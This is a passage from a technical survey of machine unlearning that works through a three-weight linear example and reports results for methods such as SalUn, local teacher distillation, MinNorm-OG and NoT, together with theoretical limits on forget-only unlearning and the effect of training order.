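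Zeroing the middle weight as well removes too much. The prediction on the retained example drops to 2/3, and repair raises it back to 2 by adding 2/3 to each of the first two weights. The repaired weights, (4/3, 2/3, 0), fit the retained example perfectly but differ from the retrained weights by (1/3, −1/3, 0). This difference adds 1/3 − 1/3 = 0 to the prediction on the retained example, so further fine-tuning can't remove it. The squared error on the forget example is now 16/9, more than retraining would give.

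### Is the leftover negligible?

Ding and colleagues prove in their Theorem 3 that if the retained and forget sets share no features, this kind of masking, which zeroes the forget set's weights, gives the same errors on both sets as retraining once the model is fine-tuned. For example, if the forget input were (0, 0, 1), the original weights would be (1, 1, 2), and zeroing the third weight would immediately give the retrained weights (1, 1, 0).

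If the retained and forget sets share features, the theorem shows that keeping the shared weights leaves the error on the retained set at zero. Discarding them can raise that error, and fine-tuning removes the increase only if its examples span all the retained inputs. Ding and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the shared weights. They acknowledge that the error on the forget set then differs from that of a retrained model by a projection term, but call the difference negligible under their model's assumptions.

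The three-weight example satisfies those assumptions. The masked model's error on the forget example is 4/9, while a retrained model's would be 1, so the leftover is not negligible.

If the targets come from the weights w* = (1, 1, 1), the theorem's own formula gives a forget error of 1, the same as retraining, rather than 4/9. The formula describes a model made by deleting the forget features from w* and then projecting the result onto the span of the training inputs. Masking the original model reverses this order, because the original weights are already a projection of w*. The order makes no difference if the features are distinct or if the training data determine every weight, but it changes the answer in the example. Ding and colleagues found that masked and retrained models matched on synthetic data, but that data had 40 examples and 40 features, so the original weights may have been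 close to w*, which would have hidden the effect of the order.

The advice to keep shared weights is still sensible when retained accuracy matters most. But shared weights can hold part of the forget set's influence, so keeping them may leave some of it in the model.

### Choosing which weights to change

A deep network has no weights that obviously belong to the forget set, so a practical method has to use some measurable property to choose which weights to change. SalUn, short for saliency unlearning, calculates the gradient of the loss on the forget set and selects the weights where it is largest. It then trains only those weights, using random labels for the forget set and true labels for the retained set, so removal and repair happen in the same run.

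Ding and colleagues propose retention-based masking, which uses the retained set to select the weights to train instead. It freezes the weights with large gradients on that set and trains the others as SalUn does. In the three-weight example, with small errors on both examples, SalUn would select the second and third weights. Retention-based masking would freeze the first and second and change only the third.

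The table shows their results on ResNet-18 with a forget set of randomly selected training images. "Judged unseen" is the share of forget images that a membership inference attack classified as never used in training.

| Dataset and measure | Retraining | SalUn | Retention-based masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, error on forget images | 5.80% | 2.38% | 3.24% |
| CIFAR-10, forget images judged unseen | 13.91% | 15.45% | 14.22% |
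| CIFAR-10, accuracy on retained images | 100.00% | 99.62% | 99.72% |
| CIFAR-10, accuracy on test images | 94.30% | 94.11% | 93.90% |
| CIFAR-100, error on forget images | 24.75% | 27.75% | 23.53% |
| CIFAR-100, forget images judged unseen | 49.68% | 71.42% | 69.02% |
| CIFAR-100, accuracy on retained images | 99.98% | 98.65% | 98.74% |
| CIFAR-100, accuracy on test images | 74.57% | 68.97% | 69.16% |

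SalUn and retention-based masking both came much closer to retraining than naive fine-tuning did, and neither took longer to run. When the forget set was a whole CIFAR-10 category, SalUn misclassified 99.78% of it and retention-based masking 99.98%, compared with 100% for retraining.

The case for choosing retention-based masking over SalUn is weaker. In theory, its main advantage should be better accuracy on the retained set, but the improvement with random images is about a tenth of a percentage point, smaller than the variation between runs. On CIFAR-10, however, its results on the forget images are noticeably closer to those of a retrained model.

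The CIFAR-100 results also show damage that repair didn't undo. Both methods lost more than five points of test accuracy. The attack classified about 70% of the forget images as unseen, compared with 50% after retraining. The models' outputs on these images therefore differed from their outputs on images they had never been trained on, and an attacker who knew about this difference could use it to identify the forget set.

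The experiment doesn't directly test Theorem 3, since neither method sets any weights to zero. The mask only limits which weights can change during training, and training on random labels causes the forgetting.

### Damage near the forget set

Average accuracy can hide the harm a removal step does to particular examples. Dolgova and Stich compare unlearned and retrained models one example at a time and find that they differ most on examples that resemble the forget set. In one demonstration, they deleted all the nines from a collection of handwritten digits. Under both gradient ascent and random labels, accuracy on the other digits fell more the closer they were to nines in the network's internal representation.

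The result for gradient ascent concerns linear regression with noisy targets and more examples than features, so the original model does not fit perfectly and there is a gradient to ascend. The excess error is the expected squared error on a retained example after gradient ascent, minus its expected squared error after retraining. Apart from a term that shrinks as the training set grows, this excess is proportional to the square of the inner product of the retained input and the forget input. A retained input perpendicular to the forget input therefore has almost no excess error, and doubling the inner product roughly quadruples the excess.

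For random labels, the analysis uses an overparameterized linear classifier, whose output is a logit. A logit of 0 means a probability of 50%, and a logit of 2 means about 88%. Labels chosen by coin flips push the logit of each forget example toward 0. The formula for the effect on a retained example has one term for the shrinkage from weight decay and another for the change in the forget examples' logits. The second term depends on how much of the retained input lies in the span of the forget inputs.

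Suppose the outputs in the three-weight example are logits, and there is no weight decay. Training on random labels moves the weights along (0, 1, 1) until the forget example's logit has fallen from 2 to 0, which leaves the weights at (2/3, 1/3, −1/3). The retained example's logit falls from 2 to 1, and its probability from 88% to 73%, although its label stayed the same. If training with weight decay continues until it converges, every logit tends to 0 on average, and the classifier's predictions are no better than guesses on any example.

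Their Proposition 3.3 adds repair fine-tuning on the whole retained set at the same time as the random labels. As weight decay becomes very small, the model's outputs on every retained example come to match those of the retrained model. But they need not match on new inputs. If an input is the sum of a part made from retained inputs and a part made from forget inputs, then

repaired output = retrained output − (retrained model's output on the forget part).

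In the example, this training ends at the weights (4/3, 2/3, −2/3), which give a logit of 2 on the retained example and 0 on the forget example. On a new input halfway between the two, (1/2, 1, 1/2), the retrained model gives a logit of 1.5, or a probability of about 82%, and the repaired model gives a logit of 1, or about 73%. Measuring accuracy on the retained set would not reveal this difference, because the repaired model has perfect accuracy on that set.

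The repaired weights differ from the retrained ones by (1/3, −1/3, −2/3), the exact opposite of the forget example's original trace. Random labels followed by full repair reversed the trace without shrinking it. The reversal is exact because of the numbers chosen here, but its cause is general. A retrained model learns something relevant to the forget example from the retained data, which is why its logit here would be 1, so a random label is the wrong target.

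### Better targets from a local teacher

Since the right targets, the retrained model's predictions, aren't available without retraining, Dolgova and Stich approximate them with a method they call Local Teacher Distillation:

1. Use the original network's internal representation to find the retained examples most similar to the forget set.
2. Train a small network, the teacher, on those examples alone.
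3. Record the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each category for every forget example.
4. Fine-tune the original model on the retained set with its true labels and on the forget set with the teacher's probabilities.

In the three-weight example, a teacher trained from zero on the retained example predicts 1 for the forget example. Fine-tuning the original weights with the targets 2 and 1 then gives exactly (1, 1, 0). This example favors the method, since there is only one retained example and training the teacher is the same as retraining. With a real dataset, the method saves time because the teacher is small and is trained on only a fraction of the data.

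They tested it on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-56, a deeper relative of ResNet-18, and a ResNet-8 teacher. The forget set was half of the couch training images. Forgetting half of a category is harder than forgetting all of it, because the retrained model is still trained on the other half and classifies some of the deleted images correctly. The table gives average accuracies over five runs.

| Images | Retraining | Gradient ascent | Random labels | SalUn | Local teacher |
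|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 47.4% | 68.6% | 73.2% | 67.2% | 53.4% |
| All retained images | 99.9% | 98.6% | 94.6% | 94.3% | 99.4% |
| Retained couches | 99.7% | 66.6% | 88.2% | 81.2% | 97.4% |
| Test images of couches | 49.6% | 31.0% | 50.2% | 43.0% | 43.0% |

Gradient ascent damages accuracy on couches, even though average accuracy on the retained set is 98.6%. Accuracy falls by a third on the couches that should have been retained, and the model still recognizes too many of the couches it should have forgotten, so neither group's accuracy matches that of a retrained model.

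The local teacher matched retraining most closely on the forget set and on the retained couches. Its average gap from retraining across forget, retained and test accuracy and a membership inference attack was 2.4 points, compared with 6.6 for the next-best method. It took 227 seconds, while retraining took 1,559. On test images of couches, however, it was no better than SalUn, and random labels came closer to retraining. Its accuracy on the forget set also varied considerably, with a standard deviation of 8.4 points.

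The teacher's training examples strongly affect the result. When the teacher learned from random retained images instead of similar ones, the unlearned model's accuracy on the forget set fell to 20.0%, compared with 47.4% for retraining. The teacher had trained on too few couches to recognize them, so its targets assigned high confidence to wrong classes. One group of similar images is enough for couches, which are a fairly uniform forget set, but Dolgova and Stich suggest that a more varied set may need several teachers.

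### Removing what the retained set doesn't need

MinNorm-OG, an algorithm by Block and colleagues, removes the residual information directly and needs no forget data. It starts from the original model and alternates between two steps on small batches of retained examples. The first shrinks the weights while trying to keep the model's outputs on those examples the same. The second is an ordinary gradient descent step on the retained loss, which corrects any outputs that changed.

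For the shrinking step, the algorithm calculates how each output would respond to a small change in every weight. This is the gradient of the output, and it generally isn't zero even when the model's error is. The algorithm then chooses the change Δ that minimizes

‖weights + Δ‖² + λ‖Δ‖²,

subject to Δ being perpendicular to the output gradients of the sampled retained examples. The first term favors small weights, and the second limits how far the model moves in one step.

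In a linear model, the gradient of the output with respect to the weights is the input, so Δ in the three-weight example must be perpendicular to (1, 1, 0). With λ = 0, the best Δ is (1/3, −1/3, −2/3), which moves the weights to their projection onto the retained input, a projection that fine-tuning doesn't compute. With λ = 1, the step removes half of the leftover and moves the weights to (5/6, 7/6, 1/3). The step resembles weight decay, but it acts only in directions that don't change the retained predictions, so the retained gradient doesn't oppose it.

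In a deep network, output gradients describe only the effect of small changes, so a large step would disturb predictions that the algorithm is supposed to preserve. The limit on Δ and the repair steps both address this problem. To save computation, the algorithm uses only a few examples from each batch for the shrinking step, and in practice it skips that step in many passes.

On the poisoned sine curve, MinNorm-OG had the lowest median error throughout. Its median was 1.89 after 10 passes, but results varied widely, with the middle half of the trials ranging from 1.10 to 6.02. After 100 passes its median was 1.07, compared with 1.67 for fine-tuning with weight decay. A method that combined gradient ascent on the forget set with descent on the retained set reached 1.81 after 100 passes but rose to 2.29 after 1,000. The experiment suits MinNorm-OG because a small-norm network is likely to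 be smooth, as a sine curve is.

### Negating a layer

*NoT* (Khalil, Brunswic and colleagues, 2025) introduces a removal step for federated learning, in which several organizations train a shared model without exchanging their data. When one organization withdraws, the others may have no access to its data, so NoT does not use it. The server negates the weights of one layer, usually the first, and the remaining organizations fine-tune the model on their own data.

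Their justification begins with a lower bound on how long unlearning must take. They measure forgetting by the loss gap, which is the absolute difference between the loss on the retained set and the loss on the forget set. The original model fits both sets, so its gap is small, while a retrained model usually has a larger one. For training on the retained set, they prove that

time ≥ (change in loss gap)² / [L² × (drop in retained loss + A)].

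Here L is the most the loss gap can change per unit of distance the weights move. A accounts for random noise in training and is zero when there is none.

The bound holds because, in gradient descent, the gradient determines both how fast the weights move and how fast the loss falls. The squared distance the weights can move is therefore at most the time multiplied by the drop in loss. If the loss has little room to fall, the weights can move only slowly, so the gap can't change quickly either. The original model in the three-weight example has no retained loss, so the minimum time is infinite, which agrees with the finding that naive fine-tuning fails. A removal step that raises the retained loss lowers the bound.

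Khalil and colleagues estimated the bound for three networks. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the minimum computation was 3.00 × 10¹⁶ operations for naive fine-tuning and 1.04 × 10¹³ for NoT, about 2,900 times less. They describe the predicted ratios as close to the experimental ones, but the actual runs took 2.73 × 10¹⁸ operations for naive fine-tuning and 2.49 × 10¹⁸ for NoT, a difference of about 10%. The comparison isn't quite fair to NoT, because the naive fine-tuning run ended with much less forgotten. Still, a lower bound gives only the minimum computation a method needs, so a low bound for NoT doesn't show that it will be fast.

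A high loss after the removal step doesn't guarantee forgetting either, because a model can move far from the original without getting close to the retrained one. Negating all the weights in the three-weight example changes the prediction on the retained example from 2 to −2, which leaves a large error for repair to correct. But repair ends at (4/3, 2/3, −2/3), the same weights that random labels produced, with the forget example's trace reversed rather than removed.

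NoT relies on the fit between layers, which a one-layer model lacks. Each layer in a deep network has adapted to the signals it receives from the others, and negating the first layer breaks that fit. The negated layer still detects the same low-level patterns, but with the opposite sign, so the later layers can adjust without the network relearning everything. Khalil and colleagues prove a version of this for certain activation functions, the simple nonlinear functions between layers, but only conjecture that it roughly holds for ReLU, one of the most common. In their tests on a vision transformer, negating a layer worked better than adding noise to it or randomly resetting it, which both gave results similar to naive fine-tuning.

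In another test, on a single ResNet-18 with a random tenth of CIFAR-10 as the forget set, the model classified 92.41% of the forget images correctly after NoT, compared with 91.72% after retraining and 95.92% after naive fine-tuning. Its test accuracy after NoT was 92.18%, about the same as after retraining, and NoT used 23% as much computation as retraining. The results of SalUn and gradient ascent were both further from retraining overall. A method that pushes many weights toward zero came slightly closer to retraining than NoT did but needed about a third more computation than NoT.

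NoT did less well in a federated test on CIFAR-100, where one of ten participants withdrew from a shared ResNet-18. After NoT, the model classified 72% of that participant's images correctly, compared with 60% after retraining and 89% after naive fine-tuning. Negation and repair removed only a little more than half of the excess accuracy on the forget set.

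## Can unlearning succeed without the retained data?

An operator who receives a deletion request may be unable to use the retained data. A hospital may have deleted its scans after training, a licence may have expired, or the dataset may be too large to process again. Forget-only unlearning uses just the original model and the forget set. One such method, gradient ascent without repair, can reduce accuracy on retained examples that resemble the forget set. A more careful method might avoid this damage, but the original model and the forget set may still not provide enough information to determine the retrained model.

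### Two datasets, one model

Radić and colleagues use a classifier for numbers to show that the trained model and the deleted example don't always determine what retraining would produce. The classifier labels a number positive if it is at or above a threshold, which training sets at the smallest positive example. Suppose two datasets each contain a negative example at 1 and a positive example at 3. Dataset A also has a positive example at 4, and dataset B has one at 9. Training gives a threshold of 3 on both. If the example at 3 is deleted, retraining gives a threshold of 4 on dataset A and 9 on dataset B.

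A forget-only method receives the same input for both datasets, a threshold of 3 and a request to delete the example at 3, so it can't tell them apart. If it always returns 4, it is wrong for dataset B. If it picks 4 or 9 with equal probability, then half the time it returns 9 for dataset A, which retraining on A would never do. In that case, the (ε, δ) inequality requires δ to be at least 1/2, whatever the value of ε.

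Some deletion requests are easy to satisfy. If the request were to delete the example at 4 from dataset A, the threshold would stay at 3, and the method could return the original model.

Linear regression has the same problem. In the three-weight example, the original weights (2/3, 4/3, 2/3) come from a retained input (1, 1, 0) and a forget input (0, 1, 1), both with target 2, and retraining gives (1, 1, 0). But a retained input of (1, 2, 1) with target 4, combined with the same forget input, would have given the same original weights. Retraining on that retained example alone gives those weights again, so unlearning should leave them unchanged. The two possible retrained models are about 0.82 apart, so any weights a forget-only method returns are at least about 0.41 away from the correct ones in one of the two cases.

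### A lower bound on ε

Radić and colleagues turn this observation into a limit on every forget-only method. They measure how easily an observer could tell two distributions P and Q apart by the Rényi divergence,

D_α(P‖Q) = (1/(α − 1)) × log E_Q[(P/Q)^α],

where α is a number greater than 1 and E_Q is the average over outcomes drawn from Q. The divergence is zero if P and Q are identical. Their definition of unlearning uses the empty-request comparison of Sekhari and colleagues and requires the divergence to be at most ε in both directions. A method that meets this definition also satisfies (ε′, δ)-unlearning for a suitable ε′.

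Suppose that K datasets all contain the same forget set and lead to the same original model, but that the K retrained models are at least a distance Δ apart. Choose any distance r smaller than Δ/2. Let u be an upper limit, strictly between 0 and 1, on the probability that the method moves a model by more than r when it receives an empty request. Their usefulness condition keeps u small. For a learning algorithm without randomness, Theorem 3.1 gives

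ε ≥ log K + (1/γ) × log(1 − u)

and

ε ≥ (1/γ) × log((K − 1)/K) − log u,

where γ = (α − 1)/α.

The proof uses a region of radius r around each of the K retrained models. These regions don't overlap, since the models are more than 2r apart. When the method receives one of these models and an empty request, its output lands in that model's region with probability at least 1 − u. On the real request, the method has the same input for all K datasets, so it has a single output distribution, T. If T's divergence from each of the K references is at most ε, T gives each region a probability of at least e^(−ε) × (1 − u)^(1/γ). These K probabilities add up to at most 1, which gives the bound with log K.

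The other bound comes from how often the output misses a region. With two datasets, T must miss at least one of the two regions with probability at least 1/2, whereas the corresponding reference misses it with probability at most u. The less often the reference misses, the easier it is to distinguish its output from T's. For K = 2 and α = 2, a method with u = 0.01 has an ε of at least 3.2, and one with u = 0.000001 has an ε of at least 12.4. Adding more noise lowers this bound only by making the method less useful.

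The theorem also covers datasets whose original models are similar rather than identical, with a somewhat weaker bound.

### The support vector machine

For the hard-margin support vector machine, the retrained models can be arbitrarily far apart even when the request is to forget a single example. Suppose the forget example is (0.1, 0) with a positive label. One retained set contains (0.1, 0.1) as a positive example and (−0.1, −0.1) as a negative one. The other contains (0.1, −0.1) as positive and (−0.1, 0.1) as negative. The model is the shortest weight vector for which every example's weighted sum, multiplied by its label of +1 or −1, is at least 1. With the forget example, this vector is (10, 0) for both datasets. Without it, the vector is (5, 5) for the first dataset and (5, −5) for the second, which are 10 apart.

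If every input is ten times closer to the origin, the distance grows to 100. For a method that responds to an empty request by adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each of d weights, Radić and colleagues derive

ε ≥ (Δ/4 − σ√d)² / (2σ²) − (log 2)/γ

whenever Δ is greater than 4σ√d. With two weights, σ = 1, α = 2 and a distance of 100, ε is at least about 277, which is no protection at all. Since the distance has no upper limit, no finite ε holds for every dataset.

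The two retrained classifiers in the example disagree about some points because their boundaries are perpendicular. This disagreement isn't an artefact of scale, since rescaling a weight vector doesn't change which side of the boundary a point is on. If training returned only the vector's direction, the distance would be √2 instead of unlimited, and the bound on ε would be finite. The case is also somewhat relevant to neural networks, because Soudry and colleagues proved that long training of a linear classifier on the logistic loss leads toward this same boundary.

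Radić and colleagues prove that such collisions exist for any algorithm that minimizes the number of training mistakes, provided that some fixed number of labelled examples, τ, is enough to single out any one of the available classifiers. Their construction fills the forget set with τ + 1 copies of the examples that single out one classifier. These copies outweigh the rest of the dataset, so the retained examples have no effect on the original model and determine the outcome only after the deletion. This deletion request is rather extreme, though, because the forget set makes up nearly all of the data when τ is large. The threshold and support vector machine cases are more troubling because they require deleting only one example.

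### How much would the model have to store?

If a model contained a copy of its whole training set, forget-only unlearning would be easy, because the method could extract the retained data and retrain on it. So no theorem can rule out forget-only unlearning for every learner. Radić and colleagues instead ask how many bits of information about the training data a model must contain to support later deletions.

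For the threshold classifier, let n be the number of training examples and N the number of values that an input can take. The construction divides the N values into n equal bins of N/n values each and places one example at random in each bin. The ordinary threshold gives the position of one example within its bin, which takes log(N/n) bits. To handle a request to delete the smallest positive example, the model must also encode the position of the next smallest. To handle a request to delete the two smallest, it must also encode the position of the third smallest, and so on. If requests can contain up to m examples, and n is at least 2m, the model needs on the order of m × log(N/n) bits.

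With 1,000 training examples and 1,024,000 possible values, each bin has 1,024 values, so the ordinary model contains 10 bits about the data. Exact deletion requires about 1,000 bits for up to 100 examples and about 5,000 bits for up to 500, half the number needed to record every example's position. An approximate method that may return the wrong threshold with probability up to 10% needs about 850 bits for up to 100 deletions.

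A single threshold can't hold that much information, so the learner would have to output more than a threshold. The bound doesn't determine what form the extra information should take.

In ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay, the original model may contain no information about how a deletion should change it. Suppose each input belongs to one category and the model has one weight per category. Each weight is the sum of the category's labels divided by (its number of examples + λ), where λ sets the strength of the decay. If a category has C examples labelled +1 and C labelled −1, its weight is 0 whatever C is. Deleting one positive example changes the weight to −1/(2C − 1 + λ). With λ = 1, the new weight is −1/2 if C = 1 and −1/6 if C = 3, but the original weight is 0 in both cases, so it can't be used to determine which new weight is correct.

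The missing information here is only a count, which an operator could save during training. Cao and Yang essentially did this to delete examples from a naive Bayes classifier. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) applies a similar idea to networks whose features don't depend on the training data. For requests that pass certain checks, its method uses only the forget set, the published model and a compact stored summary, and produces the same output as retraining. But to cover every request, it also needs the stored features and labels of individual examples.

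Saved statistics can thus replace retained data, but someone has to choose which ones to save before the request arrives. They may also create a privacy risk, because anyone who obtains them learns more about the training data than they would from the model alone.

Radić and colleagues note that forget-only methods work in some experiments. They attribute this to easy requests, models that a deletion barely changes, substitutes for the retained data, or a weaker definition of success than closeness to retraining. Large neural networks memorize a good deal of their training data, so they might contain the information needed for a deletion. It is an open question whether a method could extract that information and still be certified.

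### The same data in a different order

A large language model goes through several stages of training, each on different data. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) shows that the order of these stages affects how local unlearning methods behave, meaning methods that update the model using only gradients computed on the forget set.

The three-weight example can illustrate the problem if training fits one example perfectly before moving on to the other. Training on the retained example first gives (1, 1, 0), and then training on the forget example gives (1, 3/2, 1/2). Training in the opposite order gives (1/2, 3/2, 1). Deleting the forget example leaves only one training example, so retraining gives (1, 1, 0) whichever order was used originally.

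Gradient ascent can move the weights only along the forget input, (0, 1, 1). The model that learned the forget example last has no error on it, so the gradient is zero and ascent changes nothing. The model that learned it first predicts 5/2 on it, above the target of 2. Ascent raises the error by pushing the prediction higher, further from the retrained model's prediction of 1. Moving the weights in the opposite direction would not reach the retrained weights either, because the first weight would stay at 1/2.

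The theorem of Yu and colleagues covers a similar setting. Two linear models train on the same two datasets in opposite orders, with a penalty at each stage for moving far from the previous weights. Both then undergo the same gradient ascent on a forget set. After t steps,

difference in weights = (I + M)^t × original difference,

where M = (2η/k) × XᵀX, X contains the k forget inputs as rows, and η is the step size. The part of the difference that lies along the forget inputs grows exponentially, and the rest stays the same. In the example, the two models' predictions on the forget example start 0.5 apart. If each step multiplies this gap by 1.2, it reaches about 3.1 after ten steps. Eventually the models are too far apart for both of them to be close to the same retrained model.

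Gradient ascent itself causes the exponential growth, and it would amplify any small difference in the same way, including one from a different random seed. The theorem also describes what happens after enough steps, but in practice people stop gradient ascent early to avoid ruining the model. Experiments would therefore have to show whether training order matters in the first few steps.

### Experiments on Llama and Qwen

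Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen language models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, in four stages. Three stages always came in the same order: following instructions, facts about fictitious authors, and mathematical reasoning. The other stage, the forget set, used 4,500 unsafe questions paired with refusals and came first, second, third or last. Removing it leaves the same three stages in the same order, so unlearning has the same target for all four versions of each model.

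They then applied three local methods to every version, which produced 60 unlearned models. The methods were gradient ascent; negative preference optimization (NPO), which limits the strength of the update once the model has moved away from the forget responses; and SimNPO, a simpler variant of NPO. They measured forgetting as the drop in the average log probability of a refusal, in its original wording and 20 rephrasings, after one pass over the forget set. The table shows the results for gradient ascent, where a higher number means more forgetting.

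| Model | Forget set first | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1B | 7.89 | 5.34 | 6.35 | 0.18 |
| Llama, 8B | 14.85 | 7.20 | 8.22 | 2.92 |
| Llama, 13B | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| Qwen, 1.5B | 5.33 | 10.08 | 8.14 | 0.55 |
| Qwen, 14B | 0.12 | 1.37 | 2.70 | −0.86 |

Every model forgot least when it had learned the forget set last, and in the 14B Qwen model refusals even became more likely. Yu and colleagues call this the recency effect and report one exception among the 15 combinations of model and method, but their scores contain two, both for SimNPO on Qwen models. Training order also affected other abilities. In the 13B and 14B models, the change in accuracy on school mathematics problems differed by more than 20 percentage points between orders.

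The recency effect may occur because a model that has just finished training on the forget set fits it closely, leaving little gradient to ascend, as in the three-weight example. But this can't explain all of the differences. For both the 1B and the 8B Llama models, models trained in two of the orders made nearly identical predictions before unlearning and still diverged within a few steps. The divergence persisted at other learning rates, and for the small Qwen model it appeared across four random seeds.

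In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues tested whether forgetting one phrasing of an answer carries over to another. They trained a 3B Llama model on 40 unsafe prompts, each with a refusal and two differently worded harmful answers, in all six possible orders. They then used gradient ascent on one of the harmful answers. In four of the orders, only the targeted wording became much less likely. In the other two, where the model had learned the targeted wording first, the likelihood of the alternative wording also fell. With only 40 prompts, this is at most a hint that older knowledge may be easier to remove thoroughly.

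These experiments all compare unlearned models with one another, not with a retrained model. They show that a local method can't match retraining for every training history, but they don't measure how far any particular model is from its retrained equivalent. Yu and colleagues conclude that a method can have at most two of three properties: it uses only forget-set gradients, it ignores the training history, and it matches retraining. Their result doesn't cover methods that use retained data, change the original training to prepare for deletion, or rely on certified procedures with greater access to the model or data. These include repair fine-tuning, SISA and most of the certified methods.

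### Facts from pretraining and from fine-tuning

The stage at which a model learned a fact also matters. *The Dual Nature of Unlearning* introduces DUAL, a benchmark of 28,600 facts from Wikidata, a public database, with ratings of how well known each fact is. It compares facts that a language model learned in pretraining, the long first stage on general text, with facts learned in later supervised fine-tuning. When the model was fine-tuned on the forget data before unlearning, forgetting was smoother and retention was 10% to 50% higher. Unlearning applied directly to a pretrained model was unstable, and either the facts tended to come back or the model lost much else.

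This may be compatible with the recency effect, under which recently learned data should be the hardest to forget. Recent facts may take longer to remove, but with less damage to other abilities. Yu and colleagues measured mainly the speed of forgetting, and they too found that slower forgetting often came with less of this damage. DUAL also tests the removal of facts rather than examples, so a good score doesn't mean that a model is close to a retrained one.

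### How much retained data is enough?

An operator may have access to only part of the retained data. Xie, Zhang and Li (2026) work out in *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality* how accurate unlearning can be when the operator has the original model, the forget set and a random sample of the retained set. Their main results are for linear regression with far more examples than weights, so the original model doesn't fit its training data perfectly.

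In this setting, the forget set provides more information than one might expect. At the original weights, the gradients on the retained set and on the forget set add up to zero, because training has minimized the total loss. The gradient on the retained set is therefore the negative of the gradient on the forget set, and the operator can calculate it without any retained data. What the forget set can't provide is the curvature of the retained loss, which determines how far the weights should move in response to that gradient. Xie and colleagues estimate the curvature from the sample:

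new weights = original weights − (1/R) × C⁻¹ × (sum of forget inputs × their errors),

where R is the number of retained examples, C is the average of xxᵀ over the sampled inputs x, and an error is the target minus the original prediction.

For example, suppose a model with one weight has retained inputs 1, 1, 3 and 3 with targets 2, 2, 6 and 6, and a forget input of 2 with target 16. The original weight is 3 and the retrained weight is 2. The error on the forget example is 16 − 6 = 10, so input times error is 20. The average squared retained input, C, is 5, so the correction is 20/(4 × 5) = 1. Subtracting it from the original weight gives the retrained weight. If the operator sampled only an input of 3, the estimate of C would be 9 and the new weight about 2.44. With only an input of 1, the new weight would be −2. A larger sample makes such errors less likely. The calculation doesn't use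 the sampled examples' targets, so the operator could use unlabelled data.

Apart from constants, the distance between the unlearned weights and the true best weights for the retained population is at most

√(d/R) + f × δ × √(d/s),

where d is the number of weights, s is the size of the sample, f is the forget set's share of the training data, and δ is the distance between the best weights for the retained population and for the forget population. The term √(d/R) is the error that retraining would have anyway, because the retained set is finite. The rest is the cost of unlearning with only a sample. Xie and colleagues prove a matching lower bound when f × δ is at most 1, so no other method with the same information can do better in the worst case except by a constant factor. This is what "minimax" means. To halve the cost of unlearning, an operator needs four times as many retained examples.

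The simulations used a model with 50 weights, 20,000 retained examples, 1,000 forget examples and δ = 2. Without its constants, the formula gives an error of 0.050 for retraining and an additional error of 0.015 with a sample of 2,000, 0.011 with 4,000 and 0.009 with 6,000. The method's simulated errors were comparable to those of retraining at all three sample sizes. With a tenth of the retained data, it also came close to retraining at predicting ratings from the text of Yelp reviews. The saving in computation was small, however, since the method took 0.25 seconds and retraining took 0.44.

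The method is meant to correct the bias that bad data introduces, not to protect privacy. It adds no noise and provides no (ε, δ) certificate. The theory also requires far more data points than weights, so it does not cover overparameterized networks.

Xie and colleagues also analyse a method resembling ordinary fine-tuning. It fits the sampled retained data with a penalty that keeps the weights near the original ones, and it never uses the forget set. With the best penalty, its error bound is the smaller of the bound for training on the sample alone and the bound for leaving the original model unchanged. With 2,000 sampled examples in the simulated setting, these are about 0.158 and 0.144 respectively, so by this measure fine-tuning is no better than leaving the model unchanged. The correction that also uses the forget set has a bound of about 0.065 with the same sample.

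Retained data restores accuracy after a removal step and also supplies information about the retrained model that the original model and the forget set may lack, such as a count, the position of the next example or the curvature of the loss. But having the data doesn't ensure forgetting, because a method has to use that information, and naive fine-tuning of an overparameterized model doesn't use it.

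## How is the information that remains defined and measured?

*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019) defines the remaining information as what someone could learn about the forget set from the unlearned model but not from the retained set. An unlearned model can therefore reveal something about the forget set without having failed to forget it. In the paper's example, one person's photographs are removed from a collection of faces, but anyone can still guess that they show two eyes. This definition was one of the first for deep networks, and later work has kept its central idea of comparing what an attacker can extract from two models.

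### Comparing what anyone could read out

The definition assumes an attacker who has the model's weights and applies some calculation to them, which Golatkar and colleagues call a readout function. The readout could be the model's error on the forget images, its confidence on them, or a calculation nobody has thought of yet. If S is the unlearning procedure and f is the readout, unlearning is perfect for f when

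KL( f(S(original model)) ‖ f(S₀(retrained model)) ) = 0,

where S₀ is some procedure that doesn't use the forget set. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions. It averages the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities over outcomes drawn from the first, and it is zero only if they are identical. Its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

S₀ cannot use the forget set. If it could, S could leave the original model unchanged while S₀ trained a new model on all the data, and the divergence would be zero even though nothing had been forgotten.

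A small divergence limits an attacker much as a small ε and δ do. By Pinsker's inequality, if the divergence is 0.02 nats, someone guessing which of two equally likely procedures produced a model is right at most 55% of the time. But the divergence is an average over outcomes, whereas the (ε, δ) inequality applies to every set of outcomes.

Golatkar and colleagues prove that the divergence, averaged over possible forget sets, also limits how much a readout can reveal about any attribute of the forget set. No readout can have a larger divergence than the weights, because a calculation on the weights can't add information. A bound on the divergence of the weights therefore applies to every possible attack.

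The distribution of a deep network's weights over all possible training runs is too complicated to calculate. Golatkar and colleagues instead compare the original and retrained models from the same random seed and average the result over seeds, which gives an upper bound. If both models receive Gaussian noise with covariance Σ, then

divergence ≤ ½ × average of (w − w′)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (w − w′),

where w is the original model's weights, after any correction, and w′ is the retrained model's. The bound shrinks if the correction brings the two sets of weights closer together, or if the noise is large in the directions in which they differ.

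### Where to add the noise

In the three-weight example, the original weights are (2/3, 4/3, 2/3) and the retrained weights are (1, 1, 0), so the squared distance between them is 2/3. Adding noise of variance 1 to each weight reduces the divergence to 1/3 of a nat but adds an error of variance 2 to the prediction on the retained example. Noise of variance 0.01 adds much less error but leaves a divergence of 33 nats.

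Better noise can be chosen because the two models differ only in a direction that doesn't affect the retained prediction. Adding noise of variance 100 only in directions perpendicular to the retained input reduces the divergence to 1/300 of a nat and keeps that prediction at exactly 2.

A deep network rarely has directions that are completely free, so Golatkar and colleagues look for the best compromise. They minimize the retained loss plus λ times the divergence, where λ sets the importance of forgetting. For a single direction, this means choosing the noise variance s that minimizes

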